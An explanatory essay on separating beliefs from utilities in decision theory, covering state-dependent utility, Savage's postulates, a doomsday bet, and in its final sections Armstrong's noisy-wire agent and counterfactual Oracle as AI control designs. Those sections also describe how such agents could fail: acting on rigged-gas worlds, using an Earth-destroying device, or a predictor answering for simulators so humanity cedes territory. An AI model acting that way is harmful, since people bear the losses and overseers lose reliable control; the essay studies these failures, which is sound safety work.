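The commenter uses the list to ask when a designer can replace a change in an agent's beliefs with a change in its utilities, and when he can do the reverse.

To imitate a change of belief, the designer multiplies the difference in utility between the two acts in each world by the probability he wants the agent to act on, divided by the probability the agent actually gives that world. For our bet, he would multiply the gain of 3 by 5/3 and the loss of 1 by 5/6. The list becomes (1, −2/3), just as if the agent gave X a probability of one third. He can even make an agent that thinks heads is possible bet as if it were impossible, by making both acts equally good if the coin lands heads. But if the agent gives a world a probability of zero, no reward will make it act as if that world were possible, because zero times any utility is still zero.

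Changing an agent's odds instead of its stakes works in fewer cases, because probabilities can't be negative. If the old and new utilities favour different acts in some world, no change in that world's probability can have the same effect as changing the utilities, unless the agent already thought the world impossible. For example, an agent that wants to guess a coin toss wrong becomes readier to call tails as it gets more evidence for heads. No belief about the coin would make an agent that wants to be right behave like that.

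The commenter mentions a way around this, which is to make some worlds look the same to the agent, but doesn't work out the details. For example, one could add worlds in which the coin looks normal but the bookmaker pays out on wrong calls. An agent that wanted to win and was sure it was in one of these worlds would call tails when it expected heads. But it would have a strange belief about the bookmaker as well as an opinion about the coin.

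### Utilities that refer to the world

The coin-caller also shows when the first exchange fails. Suppose that it cares about winning or losing and nothing else, and let d be the utility of winning minus the utility of losing. If p is its probability for heads, the list for calling heads rather than tails is

(p × d, −(1 − p) × d).

Changing the agent's utilities can change only d, which multiplies both numbers. The agent calls the likelier side if d is positive, calls the less likely side if d is negative, and is indifferent if d is zero. The ratio of p to 1 − p stays the same, so no choice of utilities can make this agent act as if it had a different probability for heads.

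An observer can therefore work out the agent's belief exactly. If the agent changes its call once the evidence favours heads by 4 to 1, its probability for heads before seeing the evidence was 0.2. The observer doesn't need to know in advance whether the agent wants to win, because he can see whether evidence for heads makes it call heads or tails. In this small case, he can infer both the agent's beliefs and its values from its choices, up to changes of scale.

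To imitate any change of belief by changing utilities, a designer needs more outcomes than worlds. He must be able to adjust the difference in utility between the two acts separately in each world. He can set one utility for each outcome, but this gives him one fewer useful adjustment than there are outcomes, because adding the same constant to every utility changes none of the differences. Without that many outcomes, he may still manage some particular changes. The coin-caller has two worlds and two outcomes, so the designer is one outcome short. The commenter expects that utilities will be able to imitate beliefs in most practical cases because there will be more possible worlds than outcomes, but this seems backwards, since each extra world makes the designer's task harder.

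Adding a third outcome is enough to change an agent's stakes without changing its odds. If losing is worth 0, winning on tails 1 and winning on heads 2, an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.2 has the list (0.4, −0.8). These numbers are in the same ratio as those of an agent that values all wins equally and gives heads a probability of one third.

The extra outcome could also be a different prize. Suppose that a correct call of heads wins an apple and a correct call of tails wins a pear, and that the designer makes apples worth twice as much to the agent as pears. The agent will again act as if heads had a probability of one third. But if an observer swaps the prizes, so that heads wins the pear and tails the apple, the agent's list becomes (0.2, −1.6), and it acts as if heads had a probability of one ninth. Someone who really gave heads a probability of one third, and liked both fruits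 equally, would act the same way after the swap. The observer can also recover the true odds of 1 to 4, because the doubled value of apples raised them to 1 to 2 in the first arrangement and lowered them by the same factor, to 1 to 8, in the second.

For the design to survive every such swap, the agent must care more about any prize when the coin lands heads, so its utilities have to refer to the coin itself. Armstrong's utilities refer to X in this way, because he doubles the value of everything that happens in a world with X. The commenter's utilities depend only on outcomes, which the commenter names as the main difference between the two approaches. Economists call utilities like Armstrong's state-dependent, and Tsakas (2025) explains that an observer can identify someone's beliefs from ordinary choices between acts only by assuming from the start that her utilities are not state-dependent.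 The observer of the coin-caller made that assumption when he took the agent to care only about winning and losing. He couldn't have checked it by watching more calls, because an agent that cares twice as much about winning on heads would have made the same calls with a different belief about the coin.

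## A husband's bet and a bet on the end of the world

People can value a prize more in one world than in another without any designer's help. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) gives decision theory's best-known example of this. A man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two equally likely. He can choose a bet that pays $100 if she survives or one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads.

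Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to the husband if his wife lives and nothing if she dies. The bet on her survival is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The coin pays just as often, but half of its payments would come when money was worth nothing to him, so it is worth only 25. A lottery that pays $100 with probability r is worth 50r, so he prefers the survival bet to any lottery that is less than certain to pay. An observer who assumes that he values money equally either way will conclude that he gives his wife's death a probability of zero. He bets like the agent whose reward an engineer fixed on heads, but his utility is fixed by grief.

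A less extreme reaction also misleads the observer. The table shows what happens if money would keep part of its value.

| Value of a dollar to him if she dies | Value of the survival bet | Value of a lottery that pays with probability r | Survival probability the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50r | 1 |
| 1/5 | 50 | 60r | 5/6 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 75r | 2/3 |
| 1 | 50 | 100r | 1/2 |

In the second row, he is indifferent when 60r = 50, so r is 5/6. By the same method, a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 to him, the same as a lottery with a 1/6 chance of winning. The two inferred probabilities add up to 1, so they look consistent. He believes the odds of her survival are 1 to 1, but his bets make them look like 5 to 1 because a dollar is worth five times as much to him if she lives. Armstrong's designer could have produced the same bets by multiplying an agent's stakes by five.

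The mistake could matter to the wife. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, supposes that the husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that she wants his opinion before deciding whether to undergo it. If she hires a decision theorist to infer his opinion from his bets, she may be told that his probability is 5/6 when it is 1/2.

### What P3 and P4 exclude

Savage's theory requires an agent's preferences to satisfy seven postulates. Two of them, P3 and P4, concern constant value. P3 requires that if someone prefers one prize to another outright, she also prefers it as the prize for any non-null event, whatever she would get if the event didn't happen. P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on.

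Baccelli invents two husbands who break these rules. The first would become an ascetic if his wife died, and any money he received would then be a burden to him. An extra dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and −1 if she dies. He gives her survival a probability of 2/3, so he still wants money, because an extra dollar is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him on average. But if she died, he would want less of it, which violates P3. He would also prefer a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands both heads and tails, which is worth nothing, to one that pays a dollar if she dies, which is worth −1/3. An observer who inferred his beliefs from this preference would have to conclude that he thinks his wife's death is less likely than an impossible event.

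The second husband would become cautious if his wife died. To him, x dollars would be worth x if she lived but only the square root of x if she died. He thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail. Suppose he can bet either that it will fail, or that it will succeed and a fair five-sided spinner will land on red. The second combination has a probability of one tenth. For a $100 prize, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the less likely one. For a $9 prize, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on failure. His preference between the bets changes with the prize, which violates P4 and leaves the observer unable to say which event he thinks is more likely.

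Neither husband is irrational. Baccelli points out that P4 is a requirement for the measurement to work, not a requirement on the person being measured. De Finetti's method needs people who value every dollar equally. Savage's allows for people who grow more cautious as the sums get larger, as long as they are equally cautious in every world.

The husband in Aumann's example, however, satisfies P3 and P4. If money would be worth a fifth as much to him after his wife's death, he still prefers more of it to less whether she lives or dies, as P3 requires. Doubling the prize doubles the value of every bet, so P4 holds too. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and under the theory they imply a probability of 5/6 that she survives.

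### A null event

The husband who would care about nothing if his wife died also satisfies P3, because P3 makes an exception for null events. An event is null for an agent if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what happens under that event. His wife's death is null for this man, since he doesn't care what he would receive if she died.

In Savage's theorem, an event is null if and only if it has a probability of zero. So an ignored world gets a probability of zero by definition, however likely the agent thinks it is. Baccelli distinguishes two reasons an event might be null. It is cognitively null if the agent gives it zero probability, and conatively null if the agent gives it some probability but doesn't care what he gets if it happens. (*Conation* is an old word for wanting or striving.) Heads is cognitively null for the agent that disbelieved in it and conatively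 null for the agent with a fixed reward on it, but Savage treats the two agents alike.

Asheim and Søvik (2003) also use this idea to define belief in *The semantics of preference-based belief operators*, where they derive the beliefs of players in games from their preferences. They count a state as subjectively possible for a player only if it is not null in Savage's sense, and a player has "certain belief" in an event if every state outside it is subjectively impossible. By that definition, the devastated husband certainly believes that his wife will live, even if he is sitting in the hospital waiting room expecting her to die.

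A theory could require an agent to care about what it gets in every event it doesn't think impossible, but Savage couldn't have required this for single worlds. His postulates require infinitely many worlds, divided so finely that each is null on its own, just as a dart has zero probability of landing on one exact point, and only larger events can have positive probabilities.

If null events were the only difficulty, the observer could still learn a lot. Suppose the devastated husband would pay twice as much for a ticket that pays out if his wife recovers within a week as for one that pays out if she recovers more slowly. If money is worth the same to him in both cases, he thinks a recovery within a week is twice as likely as a slower one. The ratio is the same whether he gives her death a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.99.

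### Savage's reply

Savage thought that examples of this kind misdescribe what the husband gets. The outcome of a bet is either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than just $50, and these can have different utilities. In Savage's view, an outcome can include anything a person might care about. Once the outcomes include everything the husband cares about, the value of each no longer depends on the world in which he gets it.

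The reply would solve the problem if we could get the husband to choose between the right acts. We could offer him a choice between having his wife alive if and only if the operation succeeds and having her alive if and only if a coin lands heads. The prize is now his wife's life, which has the same value in both cases. If he is indifferent, he must think the operation is as likely to succeed as the coin is to land heads.

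But under the second act, she would sometimes be alive in worlds where the operation had killed her. Even with only two sums of money and two results of the operation, the redescribed theory has four possible outcomes, and so 4 × 4 = 16 acts, each attaching an outcome to each result. Twelve of these are impossible because they attach success to a failed operation or failure to a successful one. Savage's method needs preferences over all sixteen. The husband may be able to say how he feels about the twelve impossible acts, but nobody can offer them to him, so his choices can't show how he feels about them.

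Baccelli also objects that, if we accept the reply, we could never find anyone whose utilities depend on the world. P3 and P4 are supposed to be conditions that someone's preferences might fail to meet, and the reply lets us explain away any failure by redescribing the outcomes. But economists who study insurance routinely assume that money is worth a different amount to people when they are ill. Savage was right that the husband cares about more than money, but adding his other concerns to the outcomes doesn't make those concerns any easier to observe.

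### Any positive probabilities will do

Aumann's example might look like a rare case that a careful observer could learn to recognise. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that it is not. Take any agent that maximises expected utility and gives every world a positive probability. Call the probability of a world p and the utility of what the agent gets there u. Now choose any other positive probabilities q that add up to 1. In each world,

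p × u = q × (p/q) × u.

If we replace p by q and multiply the utility in each world by p/q, every act keeps its expected utility. The agent's choices therefore fit the new probabilities as well as they fit the old ones. Since the choices are the same, they satisfy P3 and P4 under both descriptions or under neither.

The husband who would keep a fifth of his interest in money values any bet at 0.5a + 0.1b, where a is what he gets if his wife lives and b is what he gets if she dies. These are three of the descriptions that fit him:

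| Probability that she lives | Utility of a dollar if she lives | Utility of a dollar if she dies | Value of a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.5a + 0.1b |
| 5/6 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.5a + 0.1b |
| 1/10 | 5 | 1/9 | 0.5a + 0.1b |

The first row describes him correctly, and the second is what Savage's method produces. In the third, he has almost given up hope, but money is worth 45 times as much to him if she lives as if she dies. No bet on the operation could show which row is right. Watching him respond to news wouldn't help either, because evidence changes 0.5a + 0.1b in the same way in every row.

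Savage's probabilities, which textbooks often describe as unique, are unique only if we assume that a dollar has the same utility whether she lives or dies. Only the second row meets this assumption, and nothing the husband does requires us to make it. The economist Edi Karni calls constant utility a convention, and Baccelli adds that theorists tend to overlook this because they already think of belief as a willingness to bet. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* is harsher, saying that imposing such restrictions for mathematical elegance "is not good scholarship".

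Without that convention, we can infer very little about the agent's beliefs. If the agent cares what it gets when an event happens, it gives that event a probability above zero. According to Baccelli, this is the only safe conclusion. We can't even say which of two events the agent thinks is more likely.

### Constant in which currency?

In 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used an example with two currencies to show that we may not be able to choose the description in which money has a constant value, though that may still seem the natural choice. In Baccelli's version, the agent is uncertain whether a dollar will buy one euro or half a euro tomorrow.

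The agent will pay the same amount for either of two tickets. One pays a dollar if the exchange rate is one euro to the dollar, and the other pays a dollar if the rate is half a euro to the dollar. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value at both rates infers that the agent gives each rate a probability of 1/2. If the tickets pay a euro instead, the agent will pay twice as much for the second, because a euro is worth one dollar at the first rate and two dollars at the second. An observer who assumes that a euro has the same value at both rates infers probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

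Both pairs of probabilities add up to 1, and both come from the same agent on the same day. The two assumptions can't both be true, because one currency gains value against the other. It would be strange if the agent's opinion about the exchange rate depended on which currency the observer used. The problem remains even if the agent wants money only for what it can buy, because bread and petrol also change in price relative to each other. The observer would still have to choose which of them to treat as constant in value.

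Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions don't help here. Even if the agent doesn't care which way the exchange rate goes, a euro is worth twice as much to it at one rate as at the other. Some of Ramsey's successors define neutrality by choices instead: an event is neutral and has a probability of one half if the agent never minds swapping the prize it gets when the event happens with the prize it gets when it doesn't. By this test the probability is one half when the prizes are in dollars, but the agent fails the test when they are in euros. Baccelli objects that the test yields a probability only if we have already ruled out that a prize is worth more under one of the two events.

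### Asking about imaginary odds

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983 to measure the husband's utilities separately, by asking what he would choose if he had other beliefs. Suppose we ask him to imagine that his wife's chance of survival is 0.8, and he says he would then be indifferent between $5 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Let a dollar be worth 1 to him if she lives. The first option is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the second is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 times the value of a dollar if she dies. He values the two equally, so a dollar is worth 1/5 to him if she dies.

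We can now infer his beliefs from his real bets. With his actual beliefs, he is indifferent between $20 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Since $100 after her death is worth as much to him as $20 if she lives, he must think she is as likely to live as to die. We didn't have to assume that money is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies, because he told us how its value varies.

A later theorem by Karni and Schmeidler generalizes the procedure. The husband ranks imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Unlike Savage's redescribed acts, none of these lotteries is self-contradictory. The observer gets the husband's utilities from this ranking and the products of probability and utility from his real bets, then divides the products by the utilities to find his probabilities. This works only if the husband's preferences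 between amounts of money after a given result are the same in the imaginary lotteries as in the real bets.

The drawback is that the husband only says what he would do at a survival rate of 0.8. He has nothing at stake when he answers, and no one can check his answer by giving him that belief. The general theorem relies on even stranger comparisons. He may have to say which of two lotteries he prefers: one in which his wife has a 90 per cent chance of living and he gets nothing, or one in which she has a 10 per cent chance and he gets a fortune. Baccelli remarks that no choice corresponds to this comparison, because a person chooses with the beliefs he has and never chooses between sets of beliefs.

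If we are prepared to trust the husband about all this, it would be simpler to ask him for the probability. The statistician Robert Nau thinks that "unsubstantiated verbal reports" are the only way to learn someone's true probabilities. But the longer method connects the husband's probability to bets he has really made, so if he says he is hopeful and bets as if he were not, we can ask him to explain the inconsistency.

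Imaginary odds can also show whether an event is null because of the agent's beliefs or its values. If we tell the agent that disbelieves in heads to suppose that heads has a probability of one half, it will want to refuse the reckless bet, but the fixed-reward agent will still want to accept it. Similarly, the devastated husband will say he doesn't care what he gets after his wife's death, however probable we tell him to suppose it is. The observer then knows that the husband's bets don't show how likely he thinks her death is. Money after her death has no value to the husband, so the observer still can't divide by that value to calculate the probability.

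### Bets on something the agent can change

Jacques Drèze, a Belgian economist, looked for a remedy that used only choices. He studied cases where people can influence the event they are betting on, which economists call moral hazard. One of his examples is an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If the archer would win money by missing, he may miss on purpose. Drèze used this temptation as a source of information, even though it seems to make the bets a poor guide to how good the archer thinks his aim is.

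Suppose the archer believes that he hits the target seven times in ten when he tries, and knows that he can always miss on purpose. He is also a bad loser, so a dollar is worth half as much to him after a miss as after a hit. As long as he is trying, a bet that pays a dollar if he hits is worth 0.7 to him, and one that pays a dollar if he misses is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The ratio is 14 to 3, so an observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him either way would put his probability of a hit at 14/17, or about 0.82.

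Now the observer raises the prize for missing until the archer decides to miss on purpose. The observer can tell when this happens because the archer will no longer give up anything for a larger prize for a hit. At the switching point, hitting and missing are equally attractive to the archer. If the observer adds $100 to the prize for a hit, the prize for missing has to rise by $200 before the archer switches again. A dollar must therefore be worth half as much to him after a miss as after a hit. The observer doubles the 3 to correct for this, which gives odds of 14 to 6, or a probability of 0.7.

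In the survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (2000), Drèze and Rustichini conclude that choices do not identify probabilities when the agent has no influence on events. When the agent has some influence, choices identify the whole set of probabilities it can bring about if that set is full-dimensional. With two events, this means the agent can move the probability over some range. With more events, it must be able to move their probabilities independently. When the agent has less influence than this, Drèze and Rustichini use imaginary odds instead.

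Drèze's method works only for events that the agent can influence. Because the theorem about fixed rewards assumes an event outside the agent's influence, the method fails in just the cases where an agent with a fixed reward is indistinguishable from a disbeliever. It also fails for the husband, who cannot influence the outcome of his wife's operation. Drèze and Rustichini later wrote that probabilities and world-dependent utilities can be separated only to the extent that the agent has influence. Baccelli's 2019 paper disputes this and claims that, under some assumptions, choices can reveal the beliefs of an agent without influence. But he finds that the problem of separating beliefs from utilities affects agents that maximise expected utility, like the husband and both coin bettors, more than agents that follow other rules.

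### Correcting for what is already at stake

A practical observer may not need such a general theory. He could try to find out what else the person stands to gain or lose from the event and correct for it. In 1988 the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examined several ways of eliciting probabilities from experts, including lotteries and scoring rules. They showed that both an expert's existing stakes in an event and the payments the observer offers can distort the result.

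Baccelli gives the example of a visitor to a remote country who wants to know who will win an election. The local expert thinks one candidate will win, but she considers his victory such a disaster that she would have no interest in money afterwards. Judging by her bets, the visitor would conclude that he has no chance. If she merely disliked him, so that a dollar would be worth half as much to her under his government, the visitor could correct for this by doubling the odds that her bets imply.

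The visitor can easily correct the odds once he knows the factor of two, but he can't learn it from her bets. He has to assume it, ask her about it or estimate it from her circumstances, and any error in the factor becomes an error of the same size in the odds. When the factor is zero, he can't correct the odds at all, because her bets are the same whatever probability she assigns. He could instead ask an expert with no stake in the election, which is often sensible, but then he learns what the expert believes, not what she believes. Similarly, the wife in Aumann's example could ask a surgeon who has never met her, but that wouldn't give her her husband's opinion.

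Herman Rubin, another statistician, thought in 1987 that the search for a remedy was misguided. He started from axioms weaker than Savage's and did not assume that a prize has the same value in every world. These axioms imply only that a rational agent adds up one number for each world, as in the commenter's lists in reply to Armstrong. Any split of those numbers into probabilities and utilities is arbitrary, so Rubin concluded that the utility and the prior (the agent's initial probabilities) are inseparable.

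The unsplit numbers are usually enough to predict what someone will buy or which bets he will accept, and some economists are content with them. The argument is harder to accept when somebody else needs to know what he believes. The husband's unsplit numbers are 0.5 for a dollar if his wife lives and 0.1 for a dollar if she dies. They predict all his bets, but they don't help a woman who is deciding whether to have an operation. Rubin's argument shows that rational choice doesn't determine how to split these numbers into beliefs and values. To conclude that the husband has no definite opinion about his wife's chances, we would also have to assume that beliefs are nothing more than what choices determine.

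### Payment in advance

The end of the world is a null event for nearly everyone who bets money on it. A ticket that pays $100 after the end of the world is worth nothing to its owner, whether he thinks the probability of that event is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Anyone using de Finetti's method would therefore conclude that we are all certain of survival. A bet on the end of the world can be worth something to the bettor only if he is paid before it happens.

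Bryan Caplan, an American economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects artificial intelligence to destroy humanity, made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Under the terms usually reported, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky will pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if artificial intelligence has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky keeps the $100, but neither man will be alive.

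Let p be the probability that the world ends before then. If we ignore the thirteen years between the two payments, Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and expects to lose $200 × (1 − p). The bet is good for him if p is above one half and good for Caplan if p is below it. So the bet suggests that Yudkowsky puts p above one half and Caplan puts it below.

But people generally prefer to have money sooner. Let d be the value today of a dollar in 2030, adjusted for inflation, to someone sure the world will still be there. The debt costs Yudkowsky 200 × (1 − p) × d, so the bet is good for him if (1 − p) × d is less than one half and good for Caplan if it is more. The table shows the probability at which someone would be indifferent to the bet, for several yearly discount rates.

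| Yearly discount on future money | Value today of a dollar in 2030 (d) | Probability of the end at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.77 | 35% |
| 4% | 0.60 | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0.50 | about 0% |

If we assume that both men took the bet for its expected return, Caplan must give the end of the world a probability of no more than one half, unless he would rather have a dollar in 2030 than a dollar now. The terms put no such limit on Yudkowsky. If he discounts the future by more than 5.5 per cent a year, the bet would be attractive to him even if he were sure that the world was safe. The terms also don't prove that the two men disagree. Two people who both expect the world to survive could make the same deal as a loan if one was more impatient than the other.

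As with this bet, nobody has to repay a loan after the world ends. Caplan has in effect lent Yudkowsky $100 at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If a bank had offered Yudkowsky the same sum at 2 per cent, he should have preferred the bank's loan, however strongly he expected the world to end. His acceptance of the bet is therefore evidence of a high p only if he had no cheaper way to borrow. The $100 stake is also small enough that either man might have agreed for the sake of the argument.

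Payment in advance also works only if Yudkowsky uses the money in time. Suppose he invests the $100 and leaves it there until 2030. At a return of 3 per cent a year above inflation, it will grow to about $147, so he will be $53 short if the world survives. At 7 per cent, it will grow to about $241, leaving him $41 after he pays. If the world ends first, he gets nothing in either case. He should therefore refuse the bet at 3 per cent and accept it at 7 per cent, even if he gives the end of the world a probability of 99 per cent.

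## An agent that expects a signal but acts as if it will fail

An agent that gets a fixed reward if the coin lands heads has no reason to prefer one act to another once it has clearly seen heads. In 2015 Armstrong devised a thought experiment that avoids this problem. He wanted an agent that knows an event is almost certain, acts as if it were almost impossible, and still behaves sensibly after it happens.

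Someone sends a code of 100 binary digits down a wire to switch on a second machine, which will erase itself if it receives any other code. The wire runs through a noisy gas. The signal almost always gets through, but with a tiny probability, e, the gas molecules replace it with 100 random digits. The agent knows all this and has no influence over the gas. Its designer has given it the same utility in every world except those where noise replaces the signal.

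| What happens in the gas | Code that arrives | Probability | Can the agent affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal gets through | The right one | 1 − e | No |
| Noise replaces it with different digits | A wrong one | e × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Yes |
| Noise happens to produce the same digits | The right one | e × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes |

The agent is almost certain that the right code will arrive, but it ignores nearly all the worlds where that happens. In the worlds that affect its choices, failure has a weight of e × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) and arrival a weight of e × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The e cancels when the agent compares them, so it acts as if the code had one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of arriving, or about one in 10³⁰. As in the proof about the coin, e can be as small as we like, but not zero.

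Suppose the code has three digits and e is 1/1000. Noise then produces a wrong code with probability 7/8000 and the right one with probability 1/8000. The second machine is meant to guard a warehouse tonight, and the agent can pay a watchman 1 to be there in case it doesn't start. Leaving the warehouse unguarded costs 10, so hiring him saves an expected 10 × 7/8000 = 0.00875, and an ordinary agent wouldn't pay 1 for that. The agent with the fixed utility expects the same saving, but it doesn't mind paying him in worlds where the signal gets through, so his wage costs it only an expected 0.001. It hires him, although it gives the machine a 7993/8000 probability of starting.

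### When the code arrives

In the evening the right code arrives, as the agent expected. The agent's choices now depend only on worlds where noise replaced the signal but happened to produce the same digits. The second machine is running in those worlds, as it is in reality, so the agent acts as if the machine is running. It sends the watchman home because he and the machine would only get in each other's way.

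The agent keeps working at this point, although one commenter at first expected it to stop because it would have nothing to gain if the signal had got through. The agent can't tell whether the signal got through or noise happened to match it, so it carries on in case it was noise, just as the coin bettor kept betting on tails after the camera showed heads.

The agent hires the man even though it is almost sure it will send him home, because in nearly all the worlds where it sends him home, the wasted wage doesn't matter to it. It will need him in seven out of eight of the worlds that do matter to it. With the full code of 100 digits, it will need him in all but one in 10³⁰ of them.

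After the code arrives, the agent has wasted the wage in the only worlds it still cares about. A homeowner whose house did not burn down has wasted the insurance premium in the same sense, but need not regret buying the policy. The agent also would not pay in the afternoon to stop itself from sending the watchman home in the evening. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may want to restrict his later choices, because he will want something different by then. But the agent's utility stays the same, so it will still want to carry out the plan it prefers in the afternoon, which is to hire the watchman and dismiss him if the code arrives.

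### Lying to the agent instead

A designer could get the same behaviour in the afternoon by convincing an ordinary agent that the wire is broken and delivers only random digits. But evidence can overturn a false belief. Suppose this agent allows one chance in a million that the designer misinformed it. The right code is certain to arrive if the wire works, and has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of arriving if the wire is broken. When the code arrives, the odds that the wire works rise from about one in a million to more than 10²⁴ to 1. The agent will then expect the next signal to get through, and it may stop trusting the designer.

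The agent with the fixed utility has been told nothing false, so it can't discover that it was deceived. If the designer wants it to act as if each of two signals will fail, he can fix its utility in every world except those where noise replaces both signals. After the first code arrives safely, the agent will still act as if the second has only one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of arriving.

Some readers thought such an agent irrational. In the discussion of Armstrong's *An Oracle standard trick* (2015), which applies the idea to machines that answer questions, one says that people who believe one thing and act on another tend to end up in psychiatric wards. Another replies that many Christians believe the dead enter eternal bliss but still treat a death as a tragedy. Armstrong answers that the odd behaviour is "part of its value function, not its decision theory". He is right that the agent's reasoning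 is sound. It maximises expected utility, like the husband who bets everything on his wife's survival because he would have no use for money without her.

Armstrong also thinks this makes the behaviour more likely to last if the agent can rewrite its own program. Such an agent might remove a strange decision rule, but it has less reason to change its values.

Armstrong had suggested making a machine act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before the first person to read its answers could talk to anyone else. Another reader worried that a false belief about the bomb would make the machine less accurate on other subjects. Armstrong replied that the machine would have no false beliefs. Its answers could still be inaccurate, though, because they depend on how they are rewarded, as the coin bettor's forecast does. If they affect the machine's reward only in worlds where the bomb goes off, and someone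 asks for next week's price of wheat, it does best to give the price it would expect after a nuclear explosion.

### The worlds that are left

The most serious objection in the discussion of the noisy wire is that, even after strong evidence that noise did not replace the signal, the few worlds where it did would determine the agent's behaviour. Something very strange may have happened in those worlds, such as a demon deceiving the agent's instruments.

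The arrival of the right code is already evidence of this kind. Suppose that, if noise replaces the signal, there is one chance in a billion that someone has rigged the gas to reproduce the code. The agent can safely neglect this possibility before the code arrives. But random digits would match the code with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so once the code arrives, rigged gas is more than 10²¹ times as likely as a coincidence. The agent doesn't believe that anyone has rigged the gas, but it will act as if someone had, and its behaviour will depend on what it thinks such a person would do next.

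A shorter code would help. With 20 digits, the probability of a coincidence is about one in a million, so the rigged gas makes up only about a thousandth of the worlds that count after the code arrives. Beforehand, the agent would still have acted as if the code had only a one-in-a-million chance of arriving. Making the code longer than about 30 digits gains the designer very little, because the chance that somebody has rigged the gas to deliver it is one in a billion, and the agent will always act as if the code is at least that likely to arrive.

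Armstrong accepted the objection as a real concern but thought it could be solved once the principles were right, and said that nobody was likely to build the design with an actual wire in a gas. Better equipment would help. The designer could let a hidden random draw decide whether to scramble the signal, and keep the result where the agent is unlikely to learn anything about it. But the designer would have to anticipate all the evidence the agent might collect, perhaps over years, because each new sign that nothing scrambled the signal gives the strange worlds a larger share of the remaining probability.

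A later post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a similar danger for a machine that only tries to predict what people will observe. When asked whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands, the machine concludes that it is probably in a simulation built to influence machines like itself. It therefore gives the answer that the simulators would make come true, and humanity gives up territory. The simulated worlds determine its answer because they have most of the probability and the machine cares equally about being right in every world. In Armstrong's story, the strange worlds have almost no probability.

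The post's writer also expects to be in a simulation, perhaps one that will end within the hour with a message of thanks in the sky. But the writer would refuse a $100 bet that this message will appear, because the winnings would be worthless to someone about to be switched off. The writer cares little about such strange worlds and so bets almost as if they didn't exist. A designer could try to protect Armstrong's agent in the same way, by also fixing its utility in worlds with demons and rigged gases, but would have to describe those worlds before knowing what they were.

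### A device that destroys the Earth

Another commenter imagines a device that slightly raises the agent's utility if noise replaces the signal and destroys the Earth if it doesn't. Say the gain is 1 and the loss is L. An agent that was 99.9999% sure of the noise would refuse to use the device if L were above about a million. Armstrong's agent would use it however large L was, even though it knows this will almost certainly destroy the Earth.

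This is like the reckless coin bet, except that everyone else bears the loss. When a different commenter disliked tricking an intelligent machine, Armstrong replied that there was no trick, since the machine knows everything about the arrangement and doesn't care. He is right, but that indifference is also why the device is so dangerous. A deceived agent might doubt the lie enough to leave the device alone, whereas the agent with the fixed utility already expects the signal to work and still acts as if it will fail.

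A designer could reduce the danger by leaving the agent a small stake in the ignored worlds. Suppose he multiplies its original utility there by e/1000 instead of by zero, which is an extreme case of changing its stakes rather than its odds. The table shows roughly how much each possibility then counts in the agent's decisions, again assuming a one-in-a-billion chance that the noise is rigged.

| What happens | Weight with utility fixed | Weight with a small stake |
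|---|---|---|
| A wrong code arrives | e | e |
| The signal gets through | 0 | e/1000 |
| Random noise produces the right code | e × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | e × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Rigged noise produces the right code | e/1,000,000,000 | e/1,000,000,000 |

Before the code arrives, the agent acts as if the code had about one chance in a thousand of arriving, so it will refuse the device if destroying the Earth is more than about a thousand times as bad as the gain is good. Once the code arrives, the worlds where the signal got through count a million times as much as those with rigged gas, so the agent acts like an ordinary agent that knows the signal got through.

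This small stake has drawbacks. The designer now has to know e, which he could ignore when he fixed the utility completely. If the agent learned before the signal was sent that the gas was unusually calm, and this evidence favoured a working wire by much more than 1,000 to 1, it would stop acting as if the signal would fail. Evidence could therefore overturn its apparent disbelief, as it could a false belief. The designer can't make an agent that is careful in worlds where the wire works and whose behaviour is also completely unaffected by evidence about the wire, because its behaviour is unaffected only if it has nothing at stake in those worlds.

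### Answers that nobody reads

*An Oracle standard trick* proposes sending an Oracle's answers through a noisy channel of this kind, so that the Oracle acts as if nobody will ever read them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle, deliberate erasure replaces the gas, and the Oracle is rewarded only for erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, people read the other 99, but the Oracle ignores the worlds in which they do.

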